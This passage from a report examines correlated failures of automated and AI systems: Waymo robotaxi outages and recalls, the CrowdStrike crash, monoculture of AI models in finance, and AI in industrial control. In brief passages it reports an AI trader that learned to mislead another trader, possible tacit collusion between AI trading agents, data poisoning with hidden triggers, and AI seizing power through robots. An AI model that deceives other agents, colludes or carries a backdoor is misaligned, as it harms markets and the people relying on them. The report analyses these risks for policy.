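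If the fleet doubles to 1,600 cars and the staff does not grow, 1,200 cars end up stuck. The check that made each car safer would then leave streets blocked, only because there were more cars. Nobody outside Waymo can repeat this calculation with real figures, because the company declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has per car.

Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden surges in requests from its cars, which suggests that staff had to spot the pattern themselves during the outage. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes deal with power cuts, but another emergency could overload the same staff with different questions. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University,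 says regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

When one driverless car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping is usually safest. But when hundreds stop together, they obstruct traffic, and Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

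### Floods, freeways and recalls

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned its driving software. Recalled cars usually go to a workshop, but Waymo owns its fleet and can change the software remotely.

| Fault in the program | Cars with the fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing but not stopping for flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when all cars could drive, on the day of the incident |
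| Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway limits the day after the worst incidents; new software in every car six weeks later |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no final fix by 30 November |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software before Waymo filed the recall |

The flood recall shows the advantage of a common program, which let Waymo respond to one car's mistake by changing how the whole fleet drove. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars that same day by changing its maps and weather rules, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the federal road-safety regulator in May. The permanent fix was still in development at that time.

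Waymo's cars did worse on freeways. The company began offering driverless freeway rides to some customers in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In April 2026 cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, including five times on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

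Waymo's own safety committee caught both sets of incidents and restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The company began installing new software on 16 June and had it in every car by 29 June. But Rivers reports that the problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a driver filmed the second incident. The DMV also noted that these incidents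 followed corrective action for similar ones in May, as KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that about a week after the ban took effect, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, its second halt of the year. Waymo then issued the last two recalls in the table. The recall for police hand signals needed only a software update, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, so the cars stayed in service on city streets.

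The clearest sign of correlated failure in Waymo's record is that these incidents cluster. Five occurred in Phoenix on one day, and seven cars made the same mistake in the Bay Area on another. The road layout probably explains part of the pattern, since human drivers also follow each other into badly marked closures. But in a group of human drivers, some would notice the cones. The June update had a similar weakness, because any gap in it was present in every car.

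### Why the average improves while failures arrive together

When Waymo's engineers program its cars to avoid flooded underpasses, they make thousands of cars safer, whereas a taxi driver who learns the same lesson improves only one taxi. The fix also stays in the software when staff leave. This is a large part of why shared software can reach a low average crash rate. Mistakes in the software spread the same way, so any that remain are in every car.

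Cars that share a fault fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once. All 3,871 freeway-capable cars had the construction-zone fault, but only seven drove into the lanes on the worst day, because the others were somewhere else. Similarly, a blackout in San Francisco does not affect cars in Phoenix. Geography has limited the damage so far, but it would not help if a trigger reached every car. A faulty update could do that, and so could an intruder with access to the system that sends updates.

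Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes so far. A single failure in which 19 percent of today's fleet had an injury crash would cancel that gain. Because the fleet has fewer than 5,000 cars, such a failure would still fall far short of what the field calls a catastrophe. The possible harm grows with the fleet. If one program drove 100 million cars, and a bad update led to a fatal crash in one car in a hundred, at least a million people would die. Nothing in Waymo's record shows that such an update is likely.

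### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known example of a trigger that reached every machine is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for intruders. That day it sent customers a routine file of detection rules. For one kind of rule, the software expected 21 pieces of information but received 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart.

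Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many of them were in places that other people depended on, including airlines, hospitals and banks, because large organisations with critical systems are the ones that buy this kind of protection. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Repairs took days because there were far more broken machines than people who could fix them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

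### Staged updates, rollback and halts

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent files of detection rules to everyone at once. After the outage, it began releasing those files in stages too. In a staged update, a supplier installs the change on a small share of machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and then moves on to the next group. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

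Releasing an update in stages works well for faults that appear quickly, but badly for those that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose a new version of a driving program contains an error that appears once in every 10,000 days of driving by a single car. A trial with 50 cars over four days covers 200 car-days, so it has about a 2 percent chance of revealing the error. Once the update reaches 4,488 cars, the error will appear about every two days. A company can run a longer trial or simulate rare conditions, but it can only simulate the conditions it has thought of.

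Rollback means returning machines to the previous version of their software. It requires an earlier version without the fault and machines that can still receive instructions. Many of CrowdStrike's customers found that their machines could not. Rollback would not have helped much with construction zones, where Waymo's cars had made similar mistakes before and after the June update. Waymo instead limited where the cars could go, a cruder measure that works before anyone has found the cause.

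A regulator can impose the same kind of limit when a company is too slow. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed and weather conditions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These powers allowed the department to remove Waymo from freeways without closing its service on city streets. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of being notified.

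That last power might fail when a city needs it most. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car in gridlock can't leave an area even if the order arrives quickly. Halting a fleet is also more disruptive once a city depends on it. San Francisco could do without robotaxis for a night, but officials might hesitate to halt a fleet that had replaced a city's buses and taxis.

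So far, Waymo's failures have been local, and most have caused no injuries. The company owns every car, knows which software each one runs, and can restrict all of them within a day. The regulator deals with one operator and receives reports on its crashes and stoppages, though Waymo has not disclosed its staffing figures. CrowdStrike was a more typical software supplier. Its product ran on computers owned by thousands of other organisations, and each had to find its own technicians.

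## Banks and investors that rely on the same few models

When a bank fails, it can bring down other banks, because banks lend to each other, own similar assets and have depositors who frighten easily. Regulators have studied this problem for decades, so finance has the most developed theory of how separate firms fail together. Economists and supervisors have begun to apply that theory to AI.

### Five ways for separate firms to fail together

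In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five sources of systemic risk in finance and ask which features of AI could make each one worse. They wrote it for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. They use "systemic risk" in its usual financial sense, not as the AI Act uses it.

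| Source of systemic risk | How it brings down separate firms | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Depositors can withdraw at once, but a bank can't sell its loans quickly | News of a flaw in a widely used model could start a run |
| Common exposure | Many firms lose money in the same event | Similar models lead firms to similar investments |
| Interconnectedness | One firm's default causes losses at its lenders, and then at theirs | Errors could spread between firms whose AI systems are connected |
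| Lack of substitutes | Many firms need a service that very few suppliers offer | A few companies supply most of the leading models |
| Leverage | Firms that invested borrowed money have to sell when prices fall | Faster and more uniform selling makes the fall steeper |

A hypothetical fund shows how these sources can combine. It holds €100 of bonds, bought with €5 of its own money and €95 of loans, and its lenders limit its holdings to 20 times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2 percent, the bonds are worth €98 and the fund's own money shrinks to €3. It can now hold only €60 of bonds, so it has to sell €38 worth. The market can easily absorb one such sale. But if a hundred funds bought the same bonds because similar models recommended them, they all have to sell at once, which lowers the price and forces more sales.

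Cecchetti and colleagues describe eleven features of current AI that could worsen five sources of risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems worsens all five, while the concentration of suppliers and the uniformity of models worsen four each. The economists counted these connections but did not estimate their strength. In a shorter policy note of 2026, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cut the list to five features, keeping those three and adding excessive trust and speed. Trust matters partly because people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. A model that many banks trusted could therefore lose most of its users within days, when they had no alternative ready.

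These possibilities come mostly from reasoning rather than observed events. The available data showed that EU banks used AI mainly for customer support, fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks, and grouping clients. Asset managers used it mainly to support human decisions. The few investment funds that advertised their use of AI had performed no better or worse than others.

### What supervisors can observe

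The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) shows that authorities have limited data on AI in finance. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how many firms used AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected their data every year, and none did so more often.

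Direct measures of the problem, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, do not yet exist. The Board reports little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets, but this is weak reassurance because hardly anyone is measuring them. It does cite one suggestive study, in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Enough investors may already use ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data.

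Supervisors know more about suppliers. In a British survey described by the Board, outside companies had implemented 33 percent of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers of AI models, the top three received 44 percent of the mentions, up from 18 percent. The top three cloud companies, which rent out computing power, accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The market for specialised chips is even more concentrated. Some technology companies sell chips, cloud services and models together, so a bank that changes its model may still depend on the same company's data centres.

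Firms in the British survey said that only about 16 percent of the AI uses implemented by outside companies were highly material to their business. That limits the damage for now, but a bank judging its own dependence can't see how many other banks rely on the same supplier.

Banks and investors that rely on the same few models risk both outages and shared mistakes. In an outage, like the one CrowdStrike caused, every customer loses the service at once. A bank can prepare by keeping a second supplier, or by running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on its own computers. A shared mistake is harder to notice because the service keeps running, and a second supplier helps only if its model makes different mistakes.

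### When a better model leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms' reliance on the same algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, a problem similar to that of two lenders looking for good borrowers. Each firm can ask its own staff to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every buyer gets the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

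Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. A firm's own staff put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the vendor's algorithm does so 61 percent of the time. With a standard formula for errors in rankings (the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider), each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate is as follows:

| | Rival relies on its own staff | Rival buys the algorithm's ranking |
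|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on its own staff | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm buys the algorithm's ranking | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 43.9 percent chance, down from 44.2 percent when both relied on their staff. The chance falls because the firm that hires second has to use the same list as the first, so if the list has the wrong person at the top, nobody reassesses the candidates.

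Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm that hires after its rival does better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

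In the example, however, the chance that either firm hires the best candidate falls only from 88.4 to 87.7 percent. A much better algorithm would avoid this loss. If it put the best candidate first 72 percent of the time, each firm's chance of hiring that candidate would rise to about 47 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. This mechanism lowers the quality of ordinary decisions, which is far from catastrophic. But it explains why firms might converge on one model even when they would be better off as a group if they didn't.

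Few firms use exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore widened the idea of monoculture to include systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They measured how often every system fails the same person, compared with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

H = (observed share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (share expected by chance)

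If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse 0.1 percent of applicants. If all three wrongly refuse the same 2 percent, H is 20, because the actual rate is 20 times the rate expected by chance.

In experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems that shared an underlying model. Their failures overlapped more when the developer trained only a small final layer than when it adjusted the whole model.

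This partly supports a common reply to worries about monoculture, which is that banks adapt models with their own data and so end up with different systems. Deep retraining can reduce the overlap. But a bank that only gives a chatbot instructions and some internal documents leaves the model unchanged, so its system probably differs less from other banks' systems. Banks' data may also be very similar. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of AI trading systems, warns that firms that retrain their models on similar financial texts may still get correlated trading signals.

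### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models protects a financial system only if their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 350 language models make the same errors. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

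Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

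Chance is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking an exam also tend to choose the same ones. The study therefore shows that models' errors are far from independent, but not that a hundred models are more alike than a hundred human analysts.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, firms got worse hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they all used the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity. Applicants who found jobs were more likely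 to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model. These benefits give firms good reasons to choose similar systems.

The same pattern appears in trading decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 market scenarios. Each scenario showed the model how far an asset's price was from its true value, along with other information such as recent price trends and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more similar the rest of their trading was. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

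If N traders behave this way, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between traders' errors. The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, nearly 50 times the 0.00021 that independent traders would produce.

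Seven models is a small sample, and each model appears in several of the 21 pairs, so the statistical link with capability is probably less certain than it looks. But the larger study found the same link, so buying from several leading companies is likely to protect banks less against shared mistakes than against outages.

### AI traders in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then built a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of a language model and the rest bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, having more of them kept the price closer to the true value.

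In another version, every AI trader received the same eight comments in each round. All eight claimed that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high, and told the traders to use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, pushed the price towards the asset's true value.

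The study shows how badly a market can go wrong when everyone believes the same false story. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it had no human traders for comparison, and people who heard the same claim from every source might also have sold. Real markets also have investors who look for such mistakes and profit by betting against them.

Results from other simulations are mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread and inflated bubbles. But in experiments at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, AI agents herded less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information.

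The Federal Reserve result supports the hope that AI will reduce panic, but only the kind caused by herding, in which traders copy other people. AI traders that never copy one another can still all sell at the same moment if they analyse the same news in the same way. Some models also share human weaknesses. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that certain models were averse to losses, depending on reference points such as the price they had paid.

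AI traders may also learn to exploit each other. In one experiment in the survey, an AI trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent. The evidence on collusion is weaker. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI agents that trade electricity could come to collude without explicit agreement, but this is an untested scenario.

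None of the studies in the survey applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets. *Agentic Trading* also finds no studies of the combined effect of large numbers of AI agents on markets. It is therefore unknown whether AI traders already move real markets together.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Much simpler programs have already amplified one another's effects in a real market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

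According to the US regulators' joint investigation, high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although there were few real buyers. The Dow Jones share index fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

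An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. Prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market that day, and researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed. But it is clear that there was a feedback loop, because the fund's program treated trading volume as a sign that it could safely sell more, while other programs produced that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth.

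US regulators responded with trading halts, often called circuit breakers. Within weeks they introduced a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands that trades can't cross. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole stock market. Trading now stops when the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 and 20 percent. These rules halted the market four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

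A trading halt works when the problem is speed, because it gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense. It helps less when many firms share a mistaken belief. The first two stages of the market-wide halt each last 15 minutes, which is probably too short to find a flaw in a language model, and firms using the same models might resume selling afterwards. Halts can also cause selling. Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers a halt. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

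### Capital rules and other remedies

Capital rules, which require banks to finance part of their investments with their owners' money, work whatever causes a loss. If the invented fund had started with €10 of its own money and a limit of ten times that amount, the same 2 percent fall would have forced it to sell €18 of bonds instead of €38. Liquidity rules require banks to hold assets they can sell quickly when depositors withdraw, and central banks can lend to sound firms that run short of cash.

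Cecchetti and colleagues think that these tools are probably sufficient, but that regulators need to adjust them for AI. They propose:

- capital requirements that reflect more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks
- liquidity rules and central bank lending that can cope with faster withdrawals
- broader trading halts
- labels on financial products that use AI
- rules that make AI suppliers bear some of the losses they cause
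- more staff and computing power for supervisors.

They also write that concentrated suppliers and uniform models may require "fundamental changes" beyond the present framework. The two positions are compatible, because capital helps a bank survive a shared mistake but does not make the mistake less common. Making models more varied would be harder. Financial supervisors generally have no authority over AI suppliers, most of which are outside the EU. A bank that chose a less accurate model for the sake of variety would also bear the cost alone, while its rivals shared the benefit.

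### From a financial crisis to a catastrophe

Even a severe financial crash destroys mostly paper wealth and leaves farms, power stations and hospitals intact. Millions of people lost their jobs and homes because of the 2008 financial crisis, but cash machines kept working and supermarkets stayed open, partly because governments and central banks rescued the banks. A long depression can still cause deaths through poverty or political violence, so a financial crisis is a plausible risk factor for catastrophe.

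A financial failure would be catastrophic in itself only if it stopped payments, rather than just lowering asset prices. It would also have to disable the backup payment systems and last longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine, and governments would have to be unable to provide a substitute, such as emergency cash or guaranteed credit. A trading halt would not help, because it only delays share sales, and people would still need to buy food.

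Fraud detection is the most plausible route to catastrophe, since banks already use AI for it. Suppose most banks in a country used the same model to screen payments, and a faulty update made it block ordinary purchases. Shops would notice within minutes, and the banks could switch the model off and accept more fraud for a few days. The failure would become dangerous only if the banks had removed every other way of approving payments, or if an attacker had damaged the records of who owned what.

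People can also find other ways to pay when banks close. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, the public kept trading by accepting one another's cheques, often on the word of a shopkeeper or publican who knew the customer. This would be harder in a country where people pay mostly by card and phone, but the Irish case suggests that even a long banking failure need not stop the supply of essentials.

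Cecchetti and colleagues also consider failures that start outside finance. If an AI system running a power grid or telephone network failed, it could paralyse payments and cause a financial crisis. The outage itself would probably do most of the harm, but the loss of payments would slow the recovery because repair crews and fuel suppliers need to be paid.

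## AI in factories, power grids and water systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, turbines and production lines. An AI system's mistake in an accounts office has no physical effect until somebody acts on it, but a wrong command to a valve can change the pressure in a pipe within seconds. The possible harm is also more direct than in finance, because people need water and electricity to stay alive, and some chemical plants hold enough poison to kill thousands.

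### From the sensor to the office network

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve to correct any difference. The loop runs continuously without human help. Operators watch many loops on their screens and can change the set points. Other computers store measurements and schedule work for the whole site, and an office network handles orders and accounts.

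The Purdue model, which engineers have used for decades, numbers these layers from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show which of them AI enters. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries.

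| Level | What it contains | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves and motors | Little directly, but these devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small models detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens for one process | Models check quality and alert operators to early signs of a fault |
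| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Models forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Language models and AI agents plan work and analyse data from the plant |

The AI at levels 0 to 3 consists mostly of predictive models trained on measurements, while language models are usually used only in the office. This probably limits monoculture near the machinery, because a model that one waterworks trains on its own pumps is unlikely to have all the same flaws as another waterworks' model.

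Hazardous plants usually have a safety instrumented system that is separate from the ordinary controls. It has its own sensors and logic, and it shuts a process down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites an international technical report that applies the same idea to AI, with non-AI safety functions around the equipment that AI controls. Such a system can respond to excess pressure, for example, without establishing why the AI made a mistake.

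Most manufacturers with AI probably still use it in the office, but *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that early adopters are now moving it into the control loop. Some are exploring AI agents for battery farms, wind farms and mines. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks, and gives no figures for how many plants have put AI in the control loop. Plants can also acquire AI without much of a decision, because some equipment now comes with it built in and may need an internet connection to work, according to CISA.

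### Advice and direct control

When AI gives advice, its errors do harm only if a person acts on them. For example, a model might predict that a pump will last another two months, so a manager postpones the repair and the pump fails. Human review is a useful safeguard, but a weaker one than it seems, because operators can't examine every recommendation from scratch.

Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore an AI's warnings. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, 10 of which will fail this month. A model correctly flags 9 of those 10, but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings are real, so staff who act on all of them will take apart dozens of healthy pumps. A model that is almost always right creates the opposite problem, since staff stop checking it. If an operator has approved 500 recommendations in a row without changing one, the AI is in effect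 controlling the plant, and the operator's approval only adds a short delay.

Missing information can do as much harm as false information. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. They failed to respond as power lines went out of service, and the resulting cascade left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. The software was not AI, but an AI system that operators rely on to spot trouble could fail in the same way.

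When AI controls equipment directly, its mistakes can take effect without a person first accepting them. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

Human approval isn't always possible, however. Balancing the load on a power grid can require action within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore distinguish four arrangements:

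- full automation within fixed safety limits, for actions too fast for people
- automation under supervision, where a person can interrupt, for steady operation and maintenance forecasts
- required approval, for actions with serious consequences such as restoring service after a failure
- human command, where people set the goals and limits, for crises.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect plants to move between these arrangements as conditions change. Handing control to a human operator is probably the hardest part, and plants that depend on this handover need to practise it. An operator who has only supervised for months has to take control when the situation is least familiar, and Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information make human judgement worse in a crisis.

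### China's targets for AI in manufacturing

China has probably the largest planned programme of AI diffusion in industry. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets targets for 2027. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the plan with seven other government bodies and posted it in January 2026. The targets include:

- "deep application" of three to five general-purpose AI models in manufacturing
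- 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents
- 500 typical uses of AI for other firms to adopt
- 1,000 companies that serve as benchmarks.

The plan goes well beyond office work, calling for AI in "industrial core process control" and for agents in machine tools and robots. An appendix lists uses in individual industries, including real-time adjustment of steel production, automatic tuning of chemical processes and control of cement kilns. Provinces have added their own targets. Jiangsu's provincial government wants around 100 high-level agents in the province's factories by 2027, and an assessment of possible AI uses at every larger industrial company.

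Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 China had built more than 56,000 "basic-level" smart factories but only 15 at the highest level, and that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, gives the same percentage for the end of 2025 and defines larger manufacturers as those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so the figure isn't comparable with American or British surveys that include very small firms. CGTN also reports that AI agents covered over 70 percent of business tasks in "pioneer-level" factories, which are probably the same 15 plants.

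Like the American and British surveys, these figures don't show how much authority the AI has, but the government clearly wants AI to control more equipment directly. According to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026), the ministry was drafting another policy in October 2026 to support control systems that adapt as they work.

The target of three to five general-purpose models matters most for correlated failure. If most of the 1,000 agents run on those few models, a flaw in one model could affect steelworks, chemical plants and shipyards at the same time. The plan also calls for specialised models for every industry, which would reduce the overlap if developers retrained them thoroughly. MIIT promises safety standards, risk monitoring and a system for companies to share information about AI risks, but sets no numerical targets for them. Officials who must deliver 1,000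 agents by 2027 may find that easier than testing them well.

### Industrial robots and workplace accidents

Robots have killed factory workers since at least 1979, when one struck Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, or fewer than two a year. In most cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

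Factories traditionally protect people from a robot with a fence and a switch on the gate that cuts the robot's power when somebody enters. This works because the robot stays in one place. AI allows robots to move among people and handle objects in positions that nobody programmed in advance, so engineers have to replace the fence with speed limits, force limits and sensors that detect people nearby. Mobile robots also make errors that a fixed arm doesn't. For instance, a mobile robot can lose track of where it is if it mistakes one landmark for another.

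Companies are also installing robots faster. JAKA Robotics told Xinhua that it had cut the time to set up a robot for a new task from 12 months to 57 days. Faster installation helps customers but leaves less time to find rare faults.

More robots could therefore mean more accidents, unless they replace work that is even more dangerous. But a fatal accident usually kills one person, and even a bad update that made 1,000 robots each injure someone would be far from a catastrophe. Robots would matter more in scenarios where an AI system uses them to seize power, which involve intent as well as malfunction.

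### New connections and lost skills

For decades, many plants kept their control networks separate from the internet, and some still do. AI gives plants a reason to connect these networks, because models need data. For AI systems that only advise, CISA recommends that the plant send measurements out without giving the AI permanent access to the control network. An AI system that controls equipment can introduce errors of its own, and it needs a connection back to the equipment that an intruder could also use.

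Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that operators are adding AI to critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired a security problem that they still have. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course.

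The comparison with the internet supports Pendleton and colleagues' point about cost, since protecting a network is easier before a plant depends on it. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Utilities have had internet connections for about three decades, and intruders have caused many disruptions but no lasting collapse of electricity or water supplies. Pendleton and colleagues think the potential harm is greater with AI, partly because they expect it to replace workers who could otherwise step in.

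Bad data can cause a model to make errors without any change to its software. A sensor may become dirty, or a factory may switch to a raw material that was not in the model's training data. Engineers call it "drift" when a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. An intruder could also corrupt the data deliberately. In the worst case, the model works normally until a hidden trigger makes it malfunction, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem.

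The loss of manual skills is easier to overlook because it causes no problems while the AI works. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Without workers who could do this, the blackout would have lasted much longer.

In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) also worries about the next generation of staff. If employers expect AI to take over soon, they may stop training people, and young workers may avoid the field. A country could then run short of engineers before AI was ready to replace them. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers, similar to a military reserve. Its members would, however, need regular practice on equipment that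 keeps changing.

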